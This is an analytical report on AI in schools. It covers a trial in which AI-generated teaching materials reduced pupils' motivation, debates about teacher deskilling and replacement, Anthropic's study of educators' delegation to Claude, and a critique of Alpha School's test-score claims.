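Teachers outside these schools also favour using AI to produce materials. *The Classroom AI Reality Check* cites a survey of almost 3,400 teachers in New South Wales, Australia, three-quarters of whom used AI to develop curriculum resources.

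### The principal-agent problem

Sungu and colleagues say their findings point to a principal-agent problem, an economists' term for what can go wrong when one person, the principal, depends on another, the agent, whose effort is hard to see. For example, a homeowner cannot inspect the wiring behind the plaster, so an electrician can save time by doing poor work that the homeowner then has to live with.

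In principal-agent terms, the teacher is the agent, and the pupils and their parents are the principals. A handout might need 20 minutes of editing to suit a class of 30. The editing would probably be worth doing, because it could improve an hour's lesson for all 30 pupils. But the teacher would be giving up time for the pupils' benefit, and they are unlikely to complain if the teacher skips the editing, because they never see the better handout. In the Turkish trial, nobody told pupils that their teachers were using AI.

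The problem can arise even when teachers care a great deal about their pupils, because they may not notice the harm; a fall of 0.11 SD is too small to see in class. On average, teachers in the trial did not change their minds about whether AI helps or harms learning, but those who had used AI less beforehand became more optimistic and those who had used it more became more pessimistic. Sungu and colleagues suggest that teachers are at first awed by a tool that can answer any request, then become aware of its side effects. The heavier users had some reason for pessimism, since their pupils' motivation fell further.

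In FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, Sungu describes a similar experience in his own university teaching. He says that AI output looks great at first, but that improving it and fitting it to his class takes as long as doing the work without AI. If that were true for everyone, teachers could save time only by skipping work that their pupils need. The quality ratings in the English trials suggest that it is not always true.

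Schools need to know whether teachers miss the harm or see it and accept it. If they miss it, a short pupil survey each term might be enough to change how they use the tool. If they see it but are too busy to fix it, they need time to edit, which would use some of the hours the school hoped to save.

### Why pupils might have lost interest

The researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials teachers made, so their explanations for the results are informed guesses.

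In *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026), Sungu says that AI material may be good enough technically but lacks the teacher's own style, and that uniform lessons are "a bit more boring". A teacher might explain inflation using the price of a sandwich in the school canteen. A generated handout might instead refer to a typical basket of goods, which would be correct, but few pupils would remember it.

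This fits the findings that motivation fell without a clear fall in average exam results, and that motivation fell more among pupils whose teachers used AI more. Prejudice against AI is unlikely to explain much of the effect because pupils did not know about the tool, although some may have guessed.

Pupils do not always find AI's writing dull. In the German trial of essay feedback, pupils rated immediate comments from GPT-4 as more useful and motivating than their teachers' comments, according to Walker and colleagues. Unlike a handout for a whole year group, GPT-4's comments responded to what the pupil had just written. Generic material may therefore be a bigger problem than AI authorship.

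**Less thought about the lesson.** Teachers who write their own exercises have to work out where pupils will go wrong and what to explain first. De Bruyckere (2026), in *AI Can Make Teachers More Productive. But What About The Students?*, considers the loss of this thinking a more relevant explanation than the loss of voice. Kirschner similarly argues that such preparation is central to teaching rather than clerical work.

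Differences in how teachers use AI output may better explain the exam results. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat it as a first draft, while weaker ones are more likely to use it unchanged. But the researchers did not compare what the two groups did with their drafts, so weaker teachers might have edited just as much and made poorer choices.

Teachers who can produce exercises in seconds may set more of them. Pupils might enjoy a course less if it brought an extra worksheet every week, even if each worksheet was good and sounded like their teacher.

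To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could collect and count both groups' materials and have people rate them without knowing how they were made. They could also give all the teachers the tool but ask half to supply their own examples and rewrite the lesson's main explanation. If motivation recovered in those teachers' classes, the first two explanations would look stronger than the third.

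### How far the result applies

As in the Aila trial, the comparison group could use other AI, so the trial measures the effect of adding this particular tool, with training and, for some, encouraging emails, rather than the effect of teaching with AI instead of without it. Sungu told Barshay that the findings might therefore understate the risk of relying heavily on AI. That is likely if the tool mainly led teachers to use more AI. But the tool may have been worse than what teachers would have chosen themselves, and then the result would reflect the tool more than AI in general.

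Exam scores were very high in both groups, which makes the lack of an average change hard to interpret. Pupils who already get full marks cannot score higher, and those who know far more than the exam requires can lose some of that knowledge and still get full marks. This ceiling could also exaggerate the contrast between teachers, because a loss of knowledge was more likely to show in the scores of pupils with lower marks. But those pupils also became less confident, which the ceiling cannot explain.

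The researchers did not measure motivation or confidence before the trial. Random assignment should have made the groups similar, and the statistical tests allow for chance differences between them. Still, a survey at the start would have made the estimates more precise.

GPT-4o is also an old model, and whether a newer one would do less harm depends on what caused the harm. If the cause was poor handouts, a better model should help. But if pupils were harmed because teachers thought less about the lesson, a better model could make matters worse, because teachers have less reason to change a more polished draft.

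The trial covered one semester in one Turkish school chain, which is a narrow basis for predicting effects elsewhere. I still give it more weight than surveys in which teachers say AI has improved their lessons, because it used pupils' own answers and had a comparison group.

### Broad tools and targeted tools

Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to a pupil's mistake, had the opposite effect and raised the results of weaker tutors' pupils. Walker and colleagues suggest in their November 2026 review that the two results may differ because the tools, the teaching tasks and the expertise needed to use the help well also differed.

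Broad help takes more skill to use than narrow help. A tutor using Tutor CoPilot only has to choose between a few short replies, which takes little skill. A teacher who receives four pages of lecture notes has to judge whether the order makes sense, whether the examples suit the class and whether anything is missing. Weaker teachers need the most help but may lack the expertise to make these judgements.

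Walker and colleagues acknowledge that the studies do not show which difference matters. The tutors taught one pupil at a time, while the Turkish teachers taught whole classes. The tests also differed, and Tutor CoPilot had no detectable effect on scores in the end-of-year tests, which are closer to the Turkish exams.

The review also covers some narrower tools that did not write teaching materials at all:

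- In South Korea, 234 home tutors took part in a trial of weekly AI reports on pupils' progress. Over 12 weeks the reports improved the pupils' academic performance, although "technology overload" reduced the benefit for some tutors.
- In an American trial with eight teachers and 286 middle school pupils, some teachers wore smart glasses that showed how each pupil was getting on with a computer exercise. They turned their attention to those who were struggling, and the gap between stronger and weaker pupils narrowed.
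- In a five-month trial with 369 American maths and science teachers, automated feedback on their lessons led them to ask 20% more questions that probe pupils' thinking. It had no discernible effect on how much pupils talked or reasoned.

The Korean reports and the smart glasses gave educators information about pupils but did no teaching, so neither could replace a teacher's explanation with a generic one. Both trials predate today's language models, and the smart glasses trial was tiny. The third trial shows that a targeted tool can change what teachers do without visibly benefiting pupils.

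Brazil's essay platform is a targeted tool widely used in schools. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, reports that the state of Espírito Santo rose from 11th to first place in national writing rankings after introducing the platform statewide, and that the programme later expanded nationwide. This rise is weaker evidence than the randomised trial, because other things in the state may have changed at the same time.

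The results favour targeted tools, but mostly because one trial of a broad tool went badly. Whether a tool is targeted or broad also depends on how teachers use it. The Turkish tool could help with misconceptions and feedback, and might have done better if teachers had used it mainly for those purposes.

### Do pupils feel less connected to their teachers?

Pupils might also feel that AI puts distance between them and their teachers. The best-known figure comes from Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025), in *Hand in Hand*, a report by the Center for Democracy and Technology. In an online survey of 1,030 American pupils in grades 9 to 12 (roughly ages 14 to 18), 50% agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher. The figure depended on how many ways pupils said AI was used in their classes:

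| Uses of AI that pupils reported | Feel less connected to their teacher | Would rather work with AI than a teacher when they don't understand something |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 46% | 25% |
| Two or three | 48% | 38% |
| Four to six | 56% | 52% |

The Center for Democracy & Technology's survey cannot show that AI in the classroom harms pupils, although *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools*, the press release for the report, describes it as "having negative effects on students". Schools that use AI in many ways may differ from others in class size, staffing or pupils' screen time. Pupils who already feel distant from their teachers may also turn to AI more often, which would produce the same pattern.

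The most puzzling result is in the first row of the table, where nearly half of the pupils who reported little or no AI in their classes still agreed that it made them feel less connected. Some may have had one bad experience, but others were probably giving their opinion of AI in general. People also tend to agree with survey statements, and this one was worded negatively.

The wording does not distinguish between a teacher who uses AI to prepare a worksheet and a class in which everyone types to a chatbot. Supporters of the proposal usually have the first in mind, but the second seems more likely to make a teacher feel distant.

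Teachers in the same research were more positive. *Rising Use of AI in Schools Comes With Big Downsides for Students* (Vilcarino and Langreo, 2025) reports that 55% said AI gave them more time to interact directly with pupils. Both groups could be right if, for example, teachers spent the extra time with a few pupils who needed help while the rest worked on screens. But the survey did not match teachers with their own pupils, so it cannot show whether pupils felt closer to the teachers who gained time.

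In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), 59% of American teachers said AI was harming trust between them and their pupils, according to Lombardo (2026). Much of this may come from pupils' use of AI, since 57% also said AI made it harder to assess what pupils know. Even teachers who never use AI can lose trust in a pupil if they suspect that a chatbot wrote the pupil's essay.

In the Center for Democracy and Technology's survey, 49% of pupils agreed that a teacher who uses AI in class is "not really doing their job". Schools that are open about AI could therefore lower pupils' opinion of a teacher whose materials are good. There is little evidence on how large that effect would be. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment in which 148 adults learning to code received feedback from a language model, labelled as coming from either a human or AI. The human label did not significantly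 increase engagement after statistical correction, but people who doubted it tended to be less engaged. Hiding the use of AI may therefore carry a risk too, if pupils work it out.

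## What happens to teachers' skills

A planning tool could save teachers time this year without harming pupils, but still leave teachers less able to plan without it in five years. This would be deskilling, which means losing a skill, or never developing it, because a tool or another person now does the work that built it. Supporters of these tools expect teachers to get better at planning, since a good draft may show them an approach they would never have thought of. The disagreement is mostly about what teachers learn by planning lessons themselves.

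### What planning teaches the teacher

In *Those Who Understand* (1986), the education researcher Lee Shulman used the term *pedagogical content knowledge* for what a good teacher of a subject knows and a graduate in the same subject may not. It includes the most useful examples, analogies and explanations for each topic, and an understanding of what makes the topic hard, especially the wrong ideas that pupils bring with them.

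Shulman thought that tests of teachers had missed this knowledge. California's 1875 exam for elementary school teachers gave only 50 of its 1,000 points to the theory and practice of teaching, and most of the rest to school subjects. By the 1980s, states were assessing how teachers organised and managed lessons, and had largely stopped testing their knowledge of the subjects they taught. Shulman suggested a harder exam, which would test whether teachers knew how preteens are most likely to misunderstand photosynthesis and how to correct them. A biology graduate could fail this exam despite knowing the subject well.

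Suppose a new teacher is planning that lesson for 12-year-olds. The teacher knows that plants use light to turn carbon dioxide and water into sugar and oxygen, and at first intends to start with the equation. But many children think plants get their food from the soil, and shops sell bottles labelled "plant food". A pupil could copy the equation perfectly and still believe the food comes from the soil.

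The teacher therefore looks for evidence against the idea and finds the willow that Jan Baptist van Helmont grew in a tub in the 17th century. In five years the tree gained about 74 kilograms, while the soil lost about 60 grams. This shows that most of the added mass didn't come from the soil, but van Helmont concluded that the tree was made of water, and the class probably will too. The teacher now needs to add a step on carbon dioxide, but many children doubt that a gas weighs anything. Weighing a bottle of fizzy drink before and after it goes flat might help.

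The finished plan might fill half a page, and a language model could produce a similar one in a minute, including the willow example. But the teacher who worked it out also knows why the willow comes before the equation and what to say when a student claims that trees are made of water. Shulman called this reworking of ideas "transformation". According to a summary by the teacher-education site INTIME, teachers have to transform ideas they already understand before they can teach them.

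Teachers get this knowledge from marking, from colleagues and from lessons that go badly, as well as from planning. A teacher who has taught photosynthesis for ten years probably learns little by writing the plan out again. The risk is greatest when the topic or the teacher is new, which is also when Aila saved teachers the most time.

### Is preparation clerical work?

The educational psychologist Paul Kirschner argues that preparing lessons is part of the real work of teaching, not paperwork around it. In his view, a plan or worksheet becomes useful only once a knowledgeable teacher has chosen the examples, anticipated the misconceptions, put the explanations in order and judged what the class already knows. Teachers come to understand the content and their pupils by making these choices. If a model makes them, the teacher has to teach from the plan without having gained that understanding.

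Kirschner accepts AI for low-stakes administration, finding resources, suggesting ideas that the teacher then evaluates, and commenting on the teacher's own proposals. For the photosynthesis lesson, the teacher could write the plan first and then ask the model what pupils might still get wrong. This would save little time, but the teacher would still have to think the lesson through.

Kirschner makes the same objection to textbooks designed to be "teacher-proof" and to relying on a colleague who has already done all the groundwork. This is consistent, but it implies that much ordinary school practice has held teachers back for decades, which would need its own evidence. He relies mainly on the trial in Turkey, where the pupils of lower-performing teachers did worse when the teachers had an AI tool. That trial tested the pupils, but did not check whether the teachers ended the term knowing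 less about how to explain their topics.

Tom Richmond, a former adviser to England's Department for Education, goes further in a paper for the Social Market Foundation, a think tank. He warns of a "cognitive collapse" in which standards fall because pupils and teachers no longer think as hard, according to Tes' *AI risks harming pupils' ability to learn, research finds*. The research Tes mentions from the paper is about pupils, so it only indirectly supports his claim about teachers.

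### Textbooks, scripts and Michael Apple

In the 1980s, American schools were buying curriculum packages that came with objectives, worksheets, tests and sometimes a script for the teacher. Michael Apple, who wrote about the intensification of teachers' work, argued at the time that teachers who only delivered such packages would lose the skill of designing a curriculum and would instead get better at managing pupils and keeping records. He drew on Harry Braverman's history of factory and office work, in which managers gained control by separating the planning of a job from the doing of it.

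In his account, workload and deskilling reinforce each other. Teachers with no time to plan rely on the package, and once they stop planning, they find it harder to do without one. Hall's *Theorising Changes in Teachers' Work* (2004) lists intensification, more central control, less autonomy and fears of deskilling as the recurrent themes in writing about teaching in developed countries.

The history of packaged lessons supports Apple's claim that teachers lose control over lessons better than his claim that they lose skills. A strict script takes decisions away from the teacher. If pupils think trees are made of water and the script doesn't cover that mistake, the teacher has to depart from the script or leave the mistake uncorrected. Researchers can document this loss of control by reading the script and watching the lesson. To show that teachers have lost a skill, they would have to test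 the same teachers over several years, which is much harder.

It is also hard to find a time before packaged materials when teachers were more skilled. Shulman quotes the memoir of Lucia Downing, who took the county teaching exam in Vermont in 1881 because her older sister was taking it. She passed and received a one-year teaching certificate at the age of 13. Teachers' formal training has grown greatly since then, as printed materials became normal. Qualifications are a crude measure of skill, but they are not evidence of a long decline.

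Textbooks also left teachers plenty to do. Shulman and his colleagues followed new secondary teachers in California and were particularly interested in how they handled muddled or incomplete chapters, because reworking a poor explanation was one way their knowledge might grow. Kirschner himself counts only two technological revolutions in education, the blackboard and the printing press, which made mass-produced textbooks possible.

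Scripts can help pupils, too. Project Follow Through, a large American study that began in the late 1960s, compared teaching programmes. Pupils taught with the tightly scripted Direct Instruction programme did better on average in basic skills than pupils in the other programmes, though researchers disputed the comparison for years. A school might reasonably accept some loss of teachers' planning skill for such a gain.

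Language models partly fit Michael Apple's account of how packaged curricula deskill teachers. A textbook is the same for every class, but a model can write the plan, explanation and quiz for a particular lesson, so it can take over work that textbooks left to the teacher. However, the packages Apple described were imposed from above, whereas most teachers choose for themselves whether to use a chatbot and can ask it to explain the plan it wrote. Teachers could lose some of this control if a school makes one tool's plans compulsory.

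### Which of a teacher's tasks are expert?

In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology offer an economic account of when automation makes a job more or less skilled. They compare two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost mainly their easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost mainly their harder tasks, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and stacking.

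| | American workers, 1980 | American workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation. Jobs left with only their harder work could be done by fewer people and paid more, while those left with only their easier work could be done by more people and paid less. In an article by MIT's Sloan business school, Thompson gives taxi drivers as another example. GPS replaced their knowledge of the streets, which led to lower wages and many more drivers.

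Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations. They compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared, and judged how expert a task was by how rare and specialised the words describing it were. Pay and employment generally moved as the model predicts. The reasoning about skill is useful, but language models may not repeat this history, which mostly involves ordinary computer programs. Many state schools also pay teachers on fixed scales, which would not respond as clerks' wages did.

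Applying it to teachers requires a judgement about how much expertise each task takes. In a hypothetical job made of four equal tasks, rated from 1 to 10 for the skill they require, paperwork might score 2, marking 5 and live teaching 7. A reader of Kirschner might rate the fourth task, planning, at 8, while a software salesman might rate it at 4.

| Average skill required | If planning is an 8 | If planning is a 4 |
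|---|---|---|
| All four tasks | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Without paperwork | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Without marking | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| Without planning | 4.7 | 4.7 |

If planning is rated as hard, automating it lowers the average expertise of a teacher's tasks from 5.5 to 4.7, but if it is rated as easy, automating it raises the average from 4.5 to 4.7. The predicted effect of automating marking also reverses with the rating of planning, because Autor and Thompson call a task expert only in comparison with the rest of the job. Of the three tasks, only paperwork has the same predicted effect in both cases.

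The model also covers who can enter the job. Workers must be able to do every remaining task, so the hardest one determines who qualifies. If live teaching is harder than planning, handing over the planning does not allow anyone new to qualify.

In practice, some parts of each of these tasks require more expertise than others. Most of the teachers whom Farooq and colleagues interviewed in Pakistan accepted AI help with lesson plans but set the learning objectives themselves. In effect, they treated deciding what pupils should learn as the expert part and writing the plan as the part they could hand over.

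Several government-school teachers would not use AI even for an easy task like marking quizzes with an answer key, because they expected pupils to look for signs that the teacher had made an effort.

*The Classroom AI Reality Check* argues that teachers need more professional knowledge to use AI, because they must know what a precise lesson looks like before they can get one out of a model. Its author, a former Spanish teacher, doubts that the typical teacher knows enough about how pupils learn, and warns against designing policy around expert users. On this view, the job comes to require more skill than many teachers have. Autor and Thompson would also predict a rise in required skill if AI automated the easier parts of planning.

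Autor and Thompson explain how much skill a job requires, while Shulman and Kirschner are concerned with where teachers get it, a problem the example of the clerks doesn't illustrate. If planning the photosynthesis lesson is how a teacher learns to answer the pupil who says trees are made of water, automating the planning removes one source of that skill, but the teacher still needs it. Unlike a taxi driver who never learned the streets and can leave the GPS on all day, a teacher cannot easily consult a model while 30 pupils wait for an answer.

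### The case that drafts build skill

People learning a skill often do better by studying a good solution than by struggling alone. In 2006, Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark argued that novices learn more from worked examples than from solving problems with little guidance. A new teacher planning a lesson from scratch is in the same position as those novices, so reading a sound plan for a photosynthesis lesson might teach that teacher more than spending an evening writing a worse one.

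However, a draft is a poor worked example if it contains mistakes the novice cannot see or lacks reasons for its choices. Lessons that experts have written and checked avoid such mistakes. In an evaluation of its ready-made lessons, Oak National Academy reports that 78% of users had applied a model or idea from one in their own teaching. Trainees, new teachers and those working outside their specialism reported the largest improvements, and new teachers valued the lessons as a pattern for structuring their own.

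Oak also says that its tool, Aila, can develop teachers' expertise. Benton (2025), in *How is Aila impacting teacher lesson planning practices, workload and expertise?*, reports that over half of the users Oak surveyed said the tool was making them think differently about planning, for example by including misconceptions and checks for understanding. A science teacher with 26 years' experience liked a practical Aila suggested, which the teacher had never tried. A university teacher educator asks trainees to generate basic ideas with Aila and then criticise them, considering whether the plan would work in their class and why.

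The last example is the most convincing, because the trainees do the judging and an experienced teacher can tell them what they missed. The survey result is weaker, because Oak asked people who were already using its tool, and thinking differently about planning doesn't necessarily mean planning better. In the independent trial, which included teachers who hardly used Aila, few felt that it had changed how they thought about planning.

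Other tools try to supply pedagogical content knowledge directly. *MisEdu-RAG* (2026) describes one that new maths teachers can ask, for example, how to help pupils who add 1⅖ and 2⅗ incorrectly. In the pilot study, 72% of new teachers spent at least an hour a week dealing with misconceptions, and one who was teaching outside their subject relied on trial and error. The paper argues that new teachers can follow the tool's steps and give more attention to pupils while they gain experience. That is plausible, and following the steps is better than guessing, but it is unclear whether doing so for mixed numbers prepares a teacher for the next mistake.

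Experienced teachers sometimes use models to learn as well. *Should There be a Teacher In-the-Loop?* (2026) cites research in which teachers planning lessons used AI to improve their understanding of the concepts. A biology teacher who has to cover circuits could ask a chatbot why a bulb doesn't use up the current, and keep asking until the answer makes sense. That builds the teacher's knowledge in a way that asking for a finished worksheet may not.

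Joint planning is good evidence for the value of teachers thinking together, but little evidence that they can borrow finished plans without harm. Teachers in Singapore spend part of their week on shared planning, and in Japanese lesson study a group of teachers plans one lesson together, watches a colleague teach it and then revises it. Defenders of AI drafts can point out that good schools have always shared planning, and argue that if borrowing a colleague's plan does no harm, borrowing a model's should be no worse. But teachers in a lesson-study group take part in the thinking and can argue about what belongs at the start of the lesson. A teacher who downloads a colleague's slides gets only the result, much as with an AI draft.

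A group can work on an AI draft in the same way. *GenAITEd Ghana* (2026) summarises studies, some of them using lesson study, in which lesson designs and teachers' knowledge improved when the group planned together and had clear guidelines for using AI. The benefits could fade in later rounds once the structured support stopped, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the organised discussion.

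### What researchers have measured

No long-term study seems to have measured whether teachers who use language models become better or worse at planning without them, and the closest recent studies measure something else.

Edraga (2026) compared lesson plans by trainee teachers of Filipino, some of whom used ChatGPT. The plans written with ChatGPT scored higher for organisation and coverage, and those written without it scored higher for creativity. Because the ChatGPT group had the tool while they wrote, their scores measure what they could produce with it, not what they had learned. Smith-Mutegi, Miles and Mohorn-Mintah (2026) followed nine early-career teachers through a course on planning with AI and found that they became more confident and competent with the technology. Using AI is a different skill from planning lessons, and nine teachers are too few to show much about either.

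*Collaboration with ChatGPT* examined how trainee primary teachers used the model to analyse pupils' answers. How well they used it depended partly on their subject knowledge and pedagogical content knowledge. Both the trainees and ChatGPT found it hard to design teaching that builds on pupils' intuitive ideas, which is an important part of pedagogical content knowledge as Shulman described it. Trainees who are weak at this may therefore get the least help with it.

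A large Australian survey that sometimes comes up in this debate shows how widely teachers use AI, but not whether they could still plan well without it. Pearson and Jensen's *AI use in schools*, published by the consultancy Learning First in May 2026, draws on more than 4,000 teachers and school leaders in New South Wales, according to Learning First's *New data shows school systems need to act on student AI use* (2026). The state's education standards authority commissioned the data, and the most urgent concern in the report is pupils using AI for assessed work, as Information Age reports. On teachers, Pearson and Jensen argue that general chatbots do not reliably reflect how pupils learn, and that AI adds value only through tools that are designed for education with experts' help and rigorously tested.

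A direct test of teachers' skills has to measure them without the tool, as researchers already do with learners. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews randomised trials in which people study with AI and then sit a test without it. In one, 95 undergraduates new to construction engineering revised from lecture slides or with an AI assistant. Those given a structured way of prompting the assistant scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than the slides group, enough to move an average student to about the 80th percentile. Those who used it as they liked scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher, which is close to no effect. The trial was small and tested students rather than teachers, but it suggests that how novices use a model could matter more than whether they use one.

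An equivalent study of teachers would randomly assign trainees to plan with or without AI for a term, then ask all of them to plan an unfamiliar lesson unaided. Shulman's question about photosynthesis would make a good second test. Repeating both tests after two years would show whether any difference lasts. Finding trainees willing to go without AI might be the hardest part. In *From Prompts to Practice*, a survey of 103 trainees on school placements, about three-quarters had used chatbots for planning tasks. However, only 13% of those invited replied, and keen users may have been more likely to reply.

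The largest new research programme will study pupils, so it will not fill this gap. In June 2026 the EEF opened a fund of up to £2.5 million to study cognitive offloading, which means using a tool to do thinking that a task would otherwise require. The tender, *The impact of Generative AI (GenAI) on learning and cognition* (2026), specifies studies of pupils in England aged 13 to 15 who use general tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers will measure outcomes such as knowledge, problem-solving and working memory. The EEF wants them to look for short-term gains that later disappear or turn into losses, and they must also consider whether disadvantaged pupils fare differently. The EEF expects the first findings in 2027, according to *New landmark programme of research to investigate the impact of Generative AI*.

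Those findings may show which kinds of thinking learners can safely hand over to AI, and the EEF's list includes planning and drafting. But a 14-year-old planning an essay has much less knowledge and experience than a graduate planning a lesson, so the results will apply only loosely to teachers. In the tender, the EEF discourages applicants from studying lesson-planning assistants, on which it aims to gather evidence elsewhere. The EEF's Copilot trial won't test unaided planning either, because the teachers will still have access to AI.

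## How the teacher's role changes, and the rules against replacement

Teachers could keep all their skills and still lose their jobs if schools decided they needed fewer teachers. Hardly anyone who promotes AI in state schools proposes this. The worry is that schools could end up cutting jobs anyway, through a series of decisions that each seem to help teachers.

### How support could turn into replacement

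Suppose a secondary school has six maths teachers. In the first year, they use a language model to draft worksheets. In the second, the head of department collects the best drafts into a shared scheme, and software starts marking the homework. In the third, a teacher leaves and the school cannot find a replacement. It puts a cover supervisor in the room, who keeps order but isn't trained to teach maths, because the slides, exercises and marking are already there. Results hold up fairly well. When the budget shrinks in the fourth year, the school stops advertising the post.

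Nobody in this story chose to replace a teacher with AI, and each step had a sensible reason. But the argument assumes that the remaining job needs less training. By Autor and Thompson's reasoning, that assumption is wrong if live teaching is the hardest part of the work. A school with no teaching applicants may still hire the supervisor, and may be slow to notice what the pupils have lost.

The shortage would also exist without AI. In the third year, pupils are probably better off with a supervisor who has a good scheme of lessons than with one who has a pile of old worksheets, so the software helps. The harm comes in the fourth year, when the school makes the temporary arrangement permanent because it no longer looks bad.

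#### What educators hand over to Claude

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied how far university staff delegate their work to it. The company analysed about 74,000 conversations from May and June 2025, all from accounts with higher-education email addresses. Software sorted the conversations into augmentation (working through a task with Claude) and automation (handing it over).

Developing curricula made up 57% of the conversations. Teaching work, which includes creating materials and practice problems, was 77.4% augmentation. Managing finances and fundraising was 65% automation. Assessing students accounted for only 7% of conversations, but 48.9% of the grading work was automation, or about one conversation in 30 overall. Anthropic calls the grading figure concerning, partly because the 22 academics it surveyed at Northeastern University thought grading was the task AI did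 worst. One of them objected that "students are not paying tuition for the LLM's time".

These labels describe only the conversation, not what happened afterwards. A lecturer who asks Claude for a grade only to check their own would probably count as automating. Another who spends ten messages getting Claude to write an entire course could count as augmenting, despite handing over far more. The study also left out schoolteachers, and its filter kept only about 1.5% of the conversations from university accounts. It covers a single two-month period, so it cannot show whether people delegate more as they get used to the tool. Repeating it every year would be a simple way to look for the increase in delegation that critics expect.

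### How many posts the saved hours would equal

A school or district with 100 teachers, each working 50 hours a week, can turn saved time into a number of posts:

*posts = 100 × hours saved per teacher ÷ 50*

| Estimate of time saved | Per teacher, per week | Total for 100 teachers | Equivalent posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aila trial | 49 minutes | 82 hours | 1.6 |
| Gallup, all teachers in schools with an AI policy | 2.3 hours | 230 hours | 4.6 |
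| Gallup, weekly AI users | 5.9 hours | 590 hours | 11.8 |

Across 100 teachers, the time saved in the trial equals fewer than two posts. The largest survey estimate equals about twelve, but only if all 100 teachers save as much time as the average weekly user believes they save.

Even if 100 teachers together save twelve posts' worth of time, that time cannot replace a teacher in the classroom, because it is scattered across their evenings and free periods. If each teacher teaches 21.9 hours a week, the average in England, removing two posts leaves about 44 hours of lessons a week without a teacher. To cover them, 44 of the remaining 98 teachers would each have to take an extra hour-long lesson. They would have to be free at the right time and know the subject, and they would have more planning and marking to do. Removing twelve posts would mean about three extra lessons a week for each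 of the 88 remaining teachers.

The school could instead merge classes, or have software teach while a less qualified adult supervises. Teachers and parents can see all of these changes on the timetable and object to them. A school would therefore find it harder to drift into replacing teachers than the story of the maths department suggests, although people notice an unfilled vacancy less than a redundancy.

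### Alpha School: guides instead of teachers

Alpha School, a chain of American private schools, has deliberately removed the traditional teacher. It says that AI tutors teach the academic curriculum and that there are "no more lectures". Pupils work through core subjects on a computer for about two hours in the morning, then spend the afternoon in workshops on skills such as public speaking.

The adults at Alpha School are called guides. They motivate and coach pupils but do not plan lessons or grade homework, according to Arshad (2026), in *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day*. The maths teacher Dan Meyer says in *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?* that the job changes from helping children learn a subject to motivating them to use the platform.

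Axios' *AI-powered Alpha Schools expands to 50 campuses* (2026) reports that Alpha pays its guides at least $100,000 a year and charges families $45,000 to $75,000. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review*, a detailed account by an Alpha parent, reports about five pupils per adult and academic work that takes closer to three hours a day than two. At that ratio, a $100,000 salary comes to about $20,000 per pupil. Alpha's main campuses therefore show what happens when a school replaces teachers with software and well-paid coaches, but they provide little evidence about schools that replace teachers to save money.

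#### What "twice as fast" means

Alpha's central claim is that its pupils learn twice as much as their peers. Piper (2026), in *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers*, explains the calculation. Pupils take MAP Growth, a standardised test that many American schools use. Each pupil's expected gain is the median gain of pupils in the same grade who started with a similar score. A typical third-grader might be expected to gain 7 points in reading between autumn and winter, and Alpha counts a gain of 14 as "2x" growth.

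The ratio becomes meaningless when the expected gain is close to zero. A ninth-grader who already reads better than 90% of the age group is expected to gain only 0.23 points from autumn to spring. A gain of 2 points, which is within normal random variation, then counts as nearly nine times the expected growth:

*2 ÷ 0.23 = 8.7*

Averaging this pupil with one who made ordinary progress gives the pair almost "5x", though neither may have learned more than usual. An Alpha parent told Piper that the school does average its results this way. Alpha also offers large prizes for good scores, so its pupils may try harder on the test than the pupils elsewhere whose scores set the benchmark.

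In October 2026 The New York Times published an analysis of data that Alpha had given it. The main result, which Riley (2026) quotes in *The future of education isn't here*, was that 42% of pupils reached the "2x" goal in both maths and reading. About half of pupils in kindergarten to grade 8 missed the goal in maths, and about one in five missed it in reading.

This result falls well short of the marketing claims, but it is not bad in itself. By definition, half of comparable pupils gain less than the expected amount, so fewer than half would gain double. Alpha's pupils probably made more progress on this test than similar pupils elsewhere, but the data cannot show whether the software, the guides, the prizes or the families were responsible.

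#### Selection and less privileged pupils

Only about a fifth of Alpha's private school pupils scored at or below the national median in maths in autumn 2025, compared with half of pupils nationally. Earlier years at Alpha may explain some of the difference, but the fees alone make its families unusual, and a private school can turn applicants away. Of the pupils who started in the lower half, 37% met the "2x" goal by winter.

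Alpha has also worked with publicly funded charter schools, which charge no fees. The Texas Tribune (2026), in an investigation with ProPublica, compared state test results with what Alpha's leaders had predicted or claimed. Unbound Academy in Arizona is an online charter school built around Alpha's platform, and its results are preliminary.

| School and measure | Alpha's figure | State test result |
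|---|---|---|
| Unbound Academy, proficient in English | 65% (predicted) | 28% |
| Unbound Academy, proficient in maths | 60% (predicted) | 10% |
| Texas Preparatory School, passing state tests | 50% to 60% (claimed) | 21%, up from 19% |

At Texas Preparatory School, the share of pupils working at grade level fell from 10% to zero during the partnership. Neither this school nor Unbound is a fair test of the full model. The Texas school was already failing and the state was about to close it, while Unbound was in its first year and has no campus where a guide can sit beside a child. Neither has a comparison group. But the results contradict the forecasts Alpha used to win public money, and they come from the kind of pupils state schools have to teach.

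Independent researchers have not been able to test the private schools. Andrew McEachin, who helped to develop the MAP tests, told Scientific American for *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* that high scores may reflect who attends the school rather than what it does for them. The article also describes a randomised experiment with similar software in a Harvard physics course, where students who used an AI tutor designed by their professors learned more than twice as much as those in an active class. But one of the professors, Kelly Miller, uses such tools to cover basic material so that she can spend class time on harder work, and she questioned the point of a school with no relationship between teacher and student.

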